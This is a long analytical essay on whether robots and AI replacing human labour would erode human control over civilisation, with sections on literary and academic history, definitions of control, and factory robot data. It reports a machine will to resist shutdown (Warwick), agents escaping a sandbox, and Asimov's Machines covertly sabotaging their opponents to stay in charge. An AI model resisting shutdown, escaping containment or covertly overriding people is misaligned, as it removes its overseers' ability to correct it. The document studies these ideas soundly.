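# Whether robots replacing human labour in defence, manufacturing and healthcare would mean a loss of human control over civilisation

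## Where the question comes from

Most public argument about robots replacing human labour is about jobs. A separate and older question is whether people would still control a society that no longer needed their work. In a country where machines ran nearly all the factories, crewed nearly all the weapons and did most of the work in hospitals, people could still own shares in the companies that made and operated the machines. They could still vote every few years, ministers could still take office and the shops could be full. Even if no machine rebelled, citizens would have lost their jobs and could no longer strike or refuse to fight, and after a generation few of them could do the work themselves. The dispute is over whether their votes and shares would still give them as much power as before.

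There is no strict definition of a robot. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, defines one as a physical machine that people can program for a variety of tasks, that interacts to some extent with its surroundings and that needs little or no input from an operator. Automation is a wider term for any use of equipment or software to carry out a process that used to need a person at each step, so it includes payroll programs as well as welding arms. An AI agent is software that takes a goal and works towards it over many steps, choosing its own actions. The imagined country would need robots to lift patients and agents to run appointments, purchasing and accounts. Displacement here means that a machine does work that a person did before. That work may be one task, a whole job, or something a society must get done to continue, such as growing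 food or defending a border.

### Butler and Čapek

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, put the idea into print in 1863. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June under the name Cellarius, applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to clocks and steam engines. Butler wrote that machines had developed much as species do, except that people selected them for their usefulness. He expected them to keep improving until they held supremacy over the earth, without a fight. He thought machines would rule humans as humans rule horses and dogs, keeping them well fed, kindly treated and probably more comfortable than before.

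Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they could not breed and needed people to build, fuel and repair them, so each side depended on the other. That protection would end, he wrote, if machines became able to reproduce without human help. He thought this remote, though he noticed that factories already used machinery to make machinery. He ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if people could not do it, their servitude had already begun.

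Much of this is parody, and the analogy with breeding proves nothing about engines. But the closing argument does not rely on the analogy. It concerns whether people could still go back to living without the machines, which depends on how they have arranged their lives, regardless of how the machines work inside.

The letter was the first part Butler wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has given up machinery. A professor had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant mankind, so they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler also included the opposing case, drawing on a second newspaper article he had written that, as he later recalled, treated machines from a different point of view. In the novel, a rival Erewhonian author argues that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On that view, a steam engine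 makes a man more powerful, and asking whether it has enslaved him makes no more sense than asking whether his own arm has. People who dismiss the worry today often argue along the same lines.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opened in Prague in January 1921 and came out in English in 1923. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, traces the word to *robota*, Czech for the labour a serf owed his lord, and calls *R.U.R.* an economics play. Čapek's robots are artificial people whom a company grows in vats and sells. In the first act, the company's business manager explains that a robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and that any factory that does not buy robots will go out of business. The general manager looks forward to a world without poverty or toil, in which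 man will be "free and supreme".

The second act takes place ten years later. American workers have risen against the robots and smashed them, and other people have armed the robots to suppress the workers. Governments have since bought robots as soldiers and fought many wars with them. The universities now petition for limits on production because human births are failing. The shareholders reject any limits, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers everywhere keep ordering more. When the heroine asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop to production, one of the company's scientists tells her that people would stone anyone who did.

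The decade before the massacre is more instructive on the question of control than the massacre itself, which is what audiences remember. Throughout those years people own the robots and place every order, yet no person or body can stop the buying, because each buyer would be worse off if it stopped alone. The play shows that a society could lose the power to change course some time before any machine disobeyed, though it is not evidence that events would go this way.

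### Speed and competition

Alexander recounts that the first industrial robot, the one-armed Unimate, began pulling hot castings from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. A year earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had given the old worry about machines a technical form. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by challenging the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He thought this belief explained why so many of his readers had laughed at Butler.

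Wiener's argument rests on feedback. To steer a process, a person has to see what it is doing, understand it, and act before the result becomes irreversible. A machine may finish its task well before anyone understands how it did so, which leaves its owner with a working switch but no way of knowing when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand, because no signal tells him where his limbs are. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and may go bankrupt, with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine could win on points in a way that destroys the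 country.

Wiener's evidence was thin. It came mainly from checkers programs that could beat the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours of practice, and a board game is very different from an economy. The point about timing has held up better, because it only requires the machine to be faster than its owner, not smarter. Engineers can address part of this problem. Alexander describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI, an AI company, built to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. He adds that the company has already had to contain agents that escaped a sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them. Such a system shortens the time between the order and the stop, but someone still has to notice a reason to give the order.

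Wiener explained how people might fail to correct a machine. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon, was more interested in why people would give machines the work, which he attributed to competition. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he argued that intelligent machines would have an overwhelming advantage in building industry in space, where people need heavy equipment to stay alive, and that people could keep up only by profoundly changing themselves. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extended the argument to the future of robots in general, which he expected economic competition to help drive.

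In *The Universal Robot*, written in the early 1990s, Moravec predicted that robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile would come on the market between 2000 and 2010. Each later decade would add an ability, first learning, then rehearsing tasks in simulation, then reasoning. After 2050 robots could replace people "in every essential task", which for Moravec included running the companies and doing the research. Production would move into the solar system and leave the earth as a subsidised nature preserve. Moravec, who regarded the machines as humanity's children, was content with this.

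His dates have held up badly. In 1978 he expected truly smart machines by 2010, but in November 2026 Alexander wrote that humanoid robots were still mostly performing for audiences, while the automation changing company payrolls consisted of wheeled machines, fixed arms and software. The forecast could still come true late. The argument from competition depends on machines eventually doing the work better or more cheaply across the board, and on nobody then being able to hold back without falling behind competitors.

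Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, applied the same reasoning to armies in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that economic incentives drive automation in industry, and that arms races would push each side to give its weapons more autonomy, a pressure governments would find hard to resist. He concluded that a machine takeover was almost inevitable. His case rested partly on an assumption that Butler's argument did not need, that machines able to modify themselves might acquire a will to survive and resist being switched off. Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant objected that computers are expressions of human power and that people use them, not the reverse. Other critics thought that people could always turn some machines against the rest.

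In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) restated the worry without its two most contested parts, a plot by machines to seize power and a sudden leap in their ability. In their account, human influence gradually declines because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, and because, they argue, economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's participation. AI researchers normally apply the word "alignment" to a program, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to institutions, meaning the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. They do not claim that present institutions are fully aligned, or that they are just.

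One measure Kulveit and colleagues use for how far the economy needs people is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. This shows how heavily production has relied on people, but also that tractors, assembly lines and computers did not reduce that reliance much. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with them across nearly all mental work. That is a forecast, and the past stability of the labour share cannot show whether it is right.

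### Unemployment, takeover and slow loss of influence

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three outcomes that can occur separately. Moravec's later book *Robot*, for example, predicts massive unemployment, then a very comfortable life in a fully automated economy, and finally robots that supplant mankind, according to the synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's. A reader could take this as a warning about wages, a warning about conquest, or neither. The Futurist (1999) described the comfortable stage as a long retirement, in which people might nevertheless sink to the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

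Mass unemployment means that people who want paid work cannot find it. They lose income and occupation, but they may keep full control of their society. If voters lost their jobs and then voted themselves a generous income from the machines' profits, they would have shown that their votes still worked. Job losses in one industry are even weaker evidence of lost control. Humans kept control of the American government while manufacturing employment fell from about 19.6 million in 1979 to about 11.5 million in 2010, a decline that economists attribute to automation, trade and rising productivity.

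The last act of *R.U.R.* is a violent takeover, in which machines with aims of their own overpower people who would have stopped them if they could. Such a takeover could happen even in a country with full employment, because it depends on the machines' aims and whether they are strong enough to achieve them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most research on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with either a sudden seizure of power of this kind or deliberate misuse of AI by people.

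A slow loss of influence has no decisive moment. Each year, what people want has less effect on what the economy produces and what the state does. The loss may be hard to see, because living standards can rise while it happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but hold a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. In the argument that Joy (2000) made famous, a small human elite keeps the influence, rather than losing it to machines, and has no further use for everyone else. Alexander argues that if an economy no longer needed to pay its people, this would show up only in the total across companies, not in any one company's accounts.

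The question of control over civilisation is about this slow loss. Unemployment could help cause it, since people whose work nobody needs have less to bargain with. The loss could also lead to a takeover, because an army of machines would be easier to turn against people who had stopped serving as soldiers.

People who take the danger seriously argue that people have kept their influence partly because rulers and employers needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Once machines fill these roles, they argue, owners and voters could keep their formal rights but lose the power behind them, and any firm or state that tried to hold back from automating would lose ground to its competitors.

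Those who reject this argue that machines, however capable, remain property and tools. People would own them, set their tasks, elect the governments that regulate them and change any arrangements they disliked. In their view, people can hand over work without giving up control, as homeowners do when they hire a builder.

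## What it means for humanity to control its civilisation

A homeowner who hires a builder stays in control without laying a brick herself, as long as the house comes out roughly as she wanted and she can change the plans or the builder along the way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same idea. It notes that people who warn about losing control to AI rarely explain what control is, and often mean only control over the machines. The paper focuses more on whether people can get what they want from life, such as food, shelter and company. It gives the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but still goes hungry because they cannot cook.

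### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. The winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because the same attempt would nearly always fail. What counts as attainable changes over time. A moon landing was unattainable for most of history, but by the mid-twentieth century it was a plausible project for a rich country.

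A person, a firm or a whole country can hold control, and the means of reaching a goal can include other people. The American moon programme, for example, needed up to 400,000 workers at its height. Replacing workers with machines changes the means. Chin and colleagues think that whether the holder loses control as a result depends on four requirements.

Whoever has control must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. A job applicant who gets no offers can apply elsewhere, or give up and retire early. An organisation can lose this freedom by spending so much on an AI system built for one purpose that it can no longer afford to switch to another.

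Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the temperature again. This is the feedback that Wiener worried about. Chin and colleagues describe one case in which nearly all of humanity had such a loop. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has been slowly recovering.

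The third requirement is a wide enough range of responses, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. A heater that copes with mild weather may be too weak for a blizzard. A stronger heater will also fail if its owner has capped its power to save fuel, because a response counts only if the system will use it. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a similar problem after it handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and Klarna said that it did the work of 700 agents. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff.

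Lastly, the goals of the people and machines doing the work must fit the goals of whoever is in charge. A delivery company can tolerate a driver who spends his evenings learning the guitar, but not one who drives the truck over the state line and sells the goods. A badly chosen incentive can do similar damage. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the codes and keep the parcels. Strict rules would make this harder, but they would also stop an honest driver from improvising when a road is closed. A company that wants workers, human or mechanical, who can handle unexpected problems has to accept that it cannot fully direct them.

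One weakness of the definition is that people could satisfy it by wanting less. Citizens who had learned to want only what the machines readily provided would reliably achieve their goals. Chin and colleagues offer a way round this by distinguishing being in control generally from being in control of a particular goal. They write *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when a goal *g* is plausible and a system *s* would reliably achieve it. People are in control generally if they can choose pairs of goals and systems that give yes, whereas control of a particular goal requires that, with *g* fixed, some system available to them gives yes. The second is the better test for a civilisation. Applying it means picking something people might come to want, such as hospitals with human nurses again, and asking whether any means available to them would achieve it.

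### Who "humanity" is

Nobody has complete control of anything. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and may manage the flock better by not trying to. Chin and colleagues conclude that a claim about control makes sense only if it specifies who holds the control and at what level. When a driver steals a company's truck, the company loses control of it but the driver has control. A manufacturer who no longer decides the order in which robots weld a car body has lost control of a detail, but may still decide which cars to make and whether to make cars at all.

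It is hard to identify who holds control at the level of the species. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having no central authority, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. Governments occasionally act on humanity's behalf, as they did over the ozone layer, but they often set a common goal without achieving it. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

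People who say that humanity is in control may have very different arrangements in mind. One is that people run their own lives, choosing their work, refusing orders and living where they like. This freedom is very valuable, but it cannot settle common affairs, because a society in which everyone had a veto would decide nothing. Another is majority rule, which can settle common affairs at the expense of whoever is outvoted. Majorities rule in this way within democratic states, but no government answers to a majority of the world's population.

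Control by a few rulers has been common in history, and robots could bring it back in a more complete form. Suppose a few hundred owners commanded all the machines that grew food, fought wars and staffed hospitals. Most people would lose their say in common affairs, and perhaps much of the control over their own lives. The species would still be in control, because humans would still set the goals and achieve them. Joy feared this outcome, which might feel no different from conquest to nearly everyone alive.

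A civilisation can also have no one in control, as in the middle years of *R.U.R.*, when nobody could stop the buying. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone is enough. The few hundred owners could lose control too, and be as stuck as Čapek's shareholders, if they competed with each other and any owner who overruled his machines soon lost his business to one who did not.

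The claim that humanity as a species has lost control needs different evidence from the claim that most people have. Proof that people own the robots counts against the claim about the species, though it does not refute it, and has almost no bearing on whether most people have lost control.

### Ways of losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three conditions that are often grouped together as "disempowerment". Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where does not dominate them, because they agree to this and the coach does it to help them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with enough food, a home, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the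 direction of civilisation.

Humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense if a single human dictator's whims controlled civilisation. A small class of robot owners could therefore dominate and incapacitate everyone else without disenfranchising humanity. Humanity could also be disenfranchised while people lived well. Bales imagines people living comfortably on an Earth they govern themselves, while machines build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves it somewhat open whether these people would count as disempowered.

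Bales wrote about machines that seize power, and mostly set aside the slower possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to steer. His categories still fit the slow case because they describe the condition people end up in, however they got there. He also shows that machines can gain some kinds of power without people losing any. Domination requires that someone be subjected, but one side can become able to do more without the other becoming able to do less. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and her patients gain years of life in which to pursue their own plans. More capable robots could likewise leave people able to do more.

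The distinction helps with the two degrees of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In relative disempowerment, wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, and people live on dividends, state payments or a basic income while markets increasingly serve the machines' own activities. Suppose people once commanded all of an economy of size 100 and later command a fifth of one ten times as large. They now have 200 to spend, twice as much as before, and can buy more of anything whose supply has grown. Their smaller share hurts them when they compete for something fixed in supply, such as land, or when only one side can win, as in a dispute over a new law, because their rivals have four times their resources.

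Kulveit and colleagues think that absolute disempowerment could begin if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rose. It could also begin if the supply chains people depend on decayed because the economy had shifted to producing other things. Either would happen only if machines or their owners competed for the same scarce resources that people need, and governments failed to set enough of them aside.

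An owner, officer, voter or minister can also keep formal control, the recognised right to decide, while losing effective control, the practical ability to make outcomes follow from their decisions. A constitutional monarch, for example, may sign every law without choosing any of them. Diplomats who call for "meaningful human control" of weapons want more than an officer's formal approval.

Chin and colleagues give a small commercial example. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, when troops killed pro-democracy protesters, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank". Many people took the slogan as mockery of the pro-democracy movement. According to the company's own investigation, an AI tool had allegedly written it. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly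 added afterwards, and nobody submitted it for approval. The reviewers had formal control but very little effective control. At a higher level, the company could still be corrected, but only after the harm was done, when customers boycotted it and the chief executive lost their job.

### Taking a function back

Restorability describes whether people who have handed over a function could realistically take it back. Klarna could promise to rehire because it still had the right to hire, the money, and a labour market full of people who could do customer service. A country where nobody had nursed a patient for forty years could not restore nursing so easily.

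*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI could lead to extinction, collapse or a lasting loss of human influence. Human control is central to its definition of the worst outcome. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way of restoring it. Handing over decisions, depending on machines or losing control for a time does not meet this standard. People need institutions through which they can shape the main goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangement, but they do not need to supervise every action or understand every component. The paper allows that people might keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

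They use two quantities to separate people's current influence from their future prospects. *H* is how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people will keep or regain their influence, given some hazardous process such as a wholesale transfer of decisions to machines. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*. Imagine two countries where *H* has fallen to 0.2, which would look the same to an observer who considered only who makes decisions today. One has kept trained staff, spare equipment and a law that lets parliament cancel any contract with a machine operator, so its *Q* might be 0.9. The other has kept none of these, and its *Q* might be 0.1.

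The figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way of measuring either quantity. *H* also leaves open how influence is distributed among people, so a nation could have a high value even if a tiny group ruled it. A more practical problem is that nobody can observe permanence. As Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, a society that has failed to recover by a certain date may still recover later, so people who waited for proof that a loss was permanent would wait until they could do nothing about it.

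For a particular industry or service, it makes more sense to treat restorability as a matter of degree, and to compare how long recovery would take with how long people could manage in the meantime. A country could go without new cars for two years while it retrained its car workers, but it could not go without food deliveries for two months. Chin and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. They argue that every complex system fails somewhere, so what matters is whether it can absorb the failure or whether the failure spreads until nothing is left to repair.

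### "The Evitable Conflict" and the claim that humanity never had control

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a hard test for these definitions because its machines mean well. In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions under an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. Byerley notices small production errors that should not happen. He suspects that the Society for Humanity, a movement hostile to the Machines, is disobeying their instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Their most basic rule forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and they have extended it to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they quietly damage the careers and businesses of their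 opponents. They also allow for disobedience, so that a manager who ignores an instruction still does what they intended.

Byerley has formal control but hardly any effective control. He does not understand what is happening, since he blames the wrong party, and the remedy he is considering would have achieved nothing. Other people can still set goals, but the Machines thwart anyone whose goal is to do without them. In Bales's terms, almost nobody is incapacitated, but humanity is completely disenfranchised. It is harder to say whether the Machines also dominate people. On one view that Bales discusses, power over others is not domination if the holder uses it for their benefit, as the Machines do. On another, it is domination if the holder could use it against them. The Machines' basic rule is supposed to prevent such use, but people cannot enforce the rule or even check how the Machines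 interpret it. Calvin expects the arrangement to last for ever, so she does not expect human control to be restored.

Byerley is horrified, but Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, reads the exchange as an early sign of Asimov's liking for central systems that make people cooperate, even against their inclinations. Calvin may be right that people are better off, but a benevolent handover could benefit people and still be a loss of control.

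Calvin also replies that humanity never controlled its future, but was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. The engineer Edward Lee makes the same claim about the real world in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021): "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He also rejects the idea that engineers decide what technology will be like. He cites the French philosopher Alain's observation that builders of fishing boats in Brittany copied earlier boats. Badly made ones sank and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee argues that software develops in the same way, through small changes that survive if users adopt them, while the users change in response. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), he adds that even if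 every deliberate design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance about the results.

Lee makes a strong case that nobody has full control over technology, but Chin and colleagues never claimed that anyone did. He concludes that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. A crew that can reliably bring a supertanker into port by nudging it controls the ship by Chin and colleagues' definition. Much of this disagreement is about what "control" means. People have only partial control, but they can still lose it.

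People have quite a lot of control to lose. Governments saved the ozone layer, and voters remove governments. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the most abhorrent past regimes relied on people, which left those people some influence and meant that a regime unable to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. This minimal influence has survived many losses of formal rights, but it could disappear if machines did the regime's work.

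In her comparison with climate, Calvin also overlooks that the Machines adapt to every attempt to escape them. People gradually became less exposed to drought by digging reservoirs, which worked because droughts do not adapt in response. Economic forces fall somewhere in between, since a regulated firm will look for ways round the rules, but it does so through people whom others can persuade, tax or prosecute.

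Under Lee's argument, anyone who claims that robots are taking control away must name a goal that some identifiable group of people could once achieve, and show that replacing human workers has put it out of reach. Showing that nobody planned the result is not enough, because nobody planned the effects of the motor car either.

Whether humanity controls a factory, an army or a hospital depends on who sets its goals and can still change them, whether those people's decisions take effect, and whether people could take the work back before going without it did them serious harm. Counting the robots there will not show this.

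## Manufacturing: replacing workers and replacing decisions

Manufacturers have used robots for longer than armies or hospitals have, so factories offer the most evidence about displacement. People also tend to confuse four different changes there. A machine can take over a task, such as welding a door frame, or a job, by doing every task that one kind of worker used to do. Machines can take over a social function, which in this sector would mean that society no longer needed people to produce its goods. Software can also replace the person who decides what to make, how much of it to make and what price to charge. This last change does not depend on the others, because it could happen in a plant full of workers who took their orders from a program instead of a manager.

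### A car plant, from one robot to none of the decisions

Suppose a plant builds large SUVs and its board decides to switch it to a small, cheap car. At any point in the plant's history, whether the plant then builds that car is a reasonable test of the board's control.

The company first buys a welding robot. An engineer programs the position of every weld, one worker loads the panels and another inspects the seams. The welder loses the task of welding but may still have a job. Engineers rewrite the program to build the small car. Mercedes-Benz has used robots for monotonous and heavy work since the 1970s, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*.

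Over the years the company buys more robots, until the plant employs no welders, though people still fit the seats and the wiring. The board can get its small car built much as before.

Suppose that nobody works on the factory floor. Managers in an office elsewhere choose the models, volumes and prices, and send instructions to the machines. The board may get its small car sooner than it would with a human workforce, because it has nobody to retrain or persuade. The welders never chose which cars to build, so replacing them does not transfer that choice to anyone else, but it does remove their power to stop the line. People would lose the social function of producing goods only if the same thing happened in nearly every factory, mine and refinery.

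Then the company lets software buy the parts. Directors set a spending limit and a list of banned suppliers, and the software compares bids and signs contracts. They can still ask for a small car, but they rely on the software to find out whether anyone sells a suitable axle and at what price. If the company let its purchasing staff go years ago, nobody at the company can check the answer.

Finally the software chooses the product as well. It analyses sales, designs the next model, sets the volume and sends the plan to the board for approval. When the directors propose a small car, the software forecasts a heavy loss. They have the right to overrule it, but they have no designers, buyers or forecasters of their own, so they cannot tell whether the forecast is sound and probably could not get the car built without the software. The board has kept its formal control but lost much of its effective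 control. This happened without replacing any workers on the factory floor, which already had none when the software began buying parts.

### Five million robots

Most factories are far from full automation. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, puts the number of industrial robots at work in 2025 at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Manufacturers installed over 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. Since the total grew by about 400,000, roughly three in ten of the new machines must have replaced old robots rather than people.

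Growth is very uneven. China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world total. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics firms installed 96,400 of these, carmakers 78,900 (a record, up 38% in a year) and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, two countries with long experience of factory robots. IFR expects annual installations worldwide to reach 806,000 in 2029.

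Workers still greatly outnumber robots. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131 (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Even in Western Europe, there were about 37 employees per robot. Because a robot can do the work of several people, this ratio does not measure how much of the work machines do, but it does show that factories without workers are not typical.

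Humanoid robots attract more attention because their human shape could, in principle, let them work in plants laid out for people. Makers shipped over 22,000 of them in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60% went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, and 19% into serving and guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, or about 2,900 robots, and warehousing for 5%. At the 2025 rate, factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

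Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that global shipments of humanoid robots had passed 38,000 for the year by the end of September, and that humanoids in factories and warehouses were still mostly in experimental projects. It also states that Toyota will bring 400,000 humanoids into its plants, but this is a misreading. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), drawing on Reuters, explains that Toyota may need about 400,000 robots of all kinds from 2028, mostly conventional equipment and partly to replace old machinery, and that it has not yet approved a budget. For comparison, makers sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional service work in all of 2025.

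The numbers are even smaller outside China. IT Brief UK, citing data from the research firm IDC, reports that the American makers Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics were mostly running pilots and had shipped only tens of units, while Tesla was testing its robot internally. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) nevertheless forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, close to the number of industrial robots that factories install now.

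### Pilots and routine production

A few humanoids already do routine factory work. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes machines from AgiBot, the largest maker, that separate sound products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate. AgiBot needed about four months to get the first workstation running, and one to two weeks for each later copy. The shorter time matters more for the speed of displacement, because a company that has paid to develop one workstation can copy it across a plant quite cheaply, provided the task stays the same.

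Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz, announced in November 2026, falls somewhere between a demonstration and routine production, and DeepMind describes it as a pilot. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid worked on active production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. It used Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle required, correcting gaps as they appeared. It succeeded 96% of the time.

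A rate of 96% is impressive for a humanoid but rather low for a car plant. If it applied to each bracket separately and nobody corrected the failures, a tray of ten would come out right only about two times in three, so someone would have to check the trays. However, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and had lost very little performance when they moved from the laboratory to the plant. That suggests the rate could rise quickly.

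Tasks that need dexterous hands are harder to automate. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous model on an Apollo with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag, 40% with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. Robots with simple two-fingered grippers did much better at factory-like tasks, succeeding in 79% of attempts at assembling tool kits and 90% at precise insertion. DeepMind calls dexterous work with several fingers challenging. Infobae reports that the newer model's success rates are 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, depending on the task, but even doubling the 36% rate for screwing in a light bulb would leave the robot failing more than a quarter of the time.

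These results help explain why the imagined plant automated its body shop before its wiring. A fixed arm can repeat a weld on a rigid panel with little information about what is in front of it, but a cable bends differently every time. The results do not show that machines will never do the wiring.

### What robots have done to jobs

The usual benchmark for the effect on employment is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in Europe. Comparing areas by their actual robot numbers could mislead, since a firm might buy robots because its town was already in trouble. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the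 share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, that would mean 60 more robots and about 200 fewer people in work.

The result was different in Germany, which had more robots. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), studied German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total employment, because growth in business services offset the job losses in manufacturing. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a new occupation. The whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from firms hiring fewer young people.

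Studies often find gains at firms that adopt robots. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people, while those that didn't lost jobs. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, found that adopters in France also grew at the expense of competitors, and that robots were associated with lower employment overall. Job growth at firms that adopt robots is therefore poor evidence that robots create jobs across an industry.

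Newer research is about the software that runs production rather than robot arms. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI initially reduced productivity and led firms to shed workers, but earlier adopters that survived grew faster afterwards. Older establishments lost the most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning structured management practices, such as setting and monitoring production targets. Some firms became worse at running their plants when they brought in AI, which matters more for control than the number of workers they let go.

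None of these studies can show what would happen if people had no other tasks to move to. For that, economists rely on models.

### How far displacement could go

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that people can. They break all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine would need. Either machines or people can do any task below a certain threshold of complexity, but only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. For example, a car still needs wiring however cheap welding becomes.

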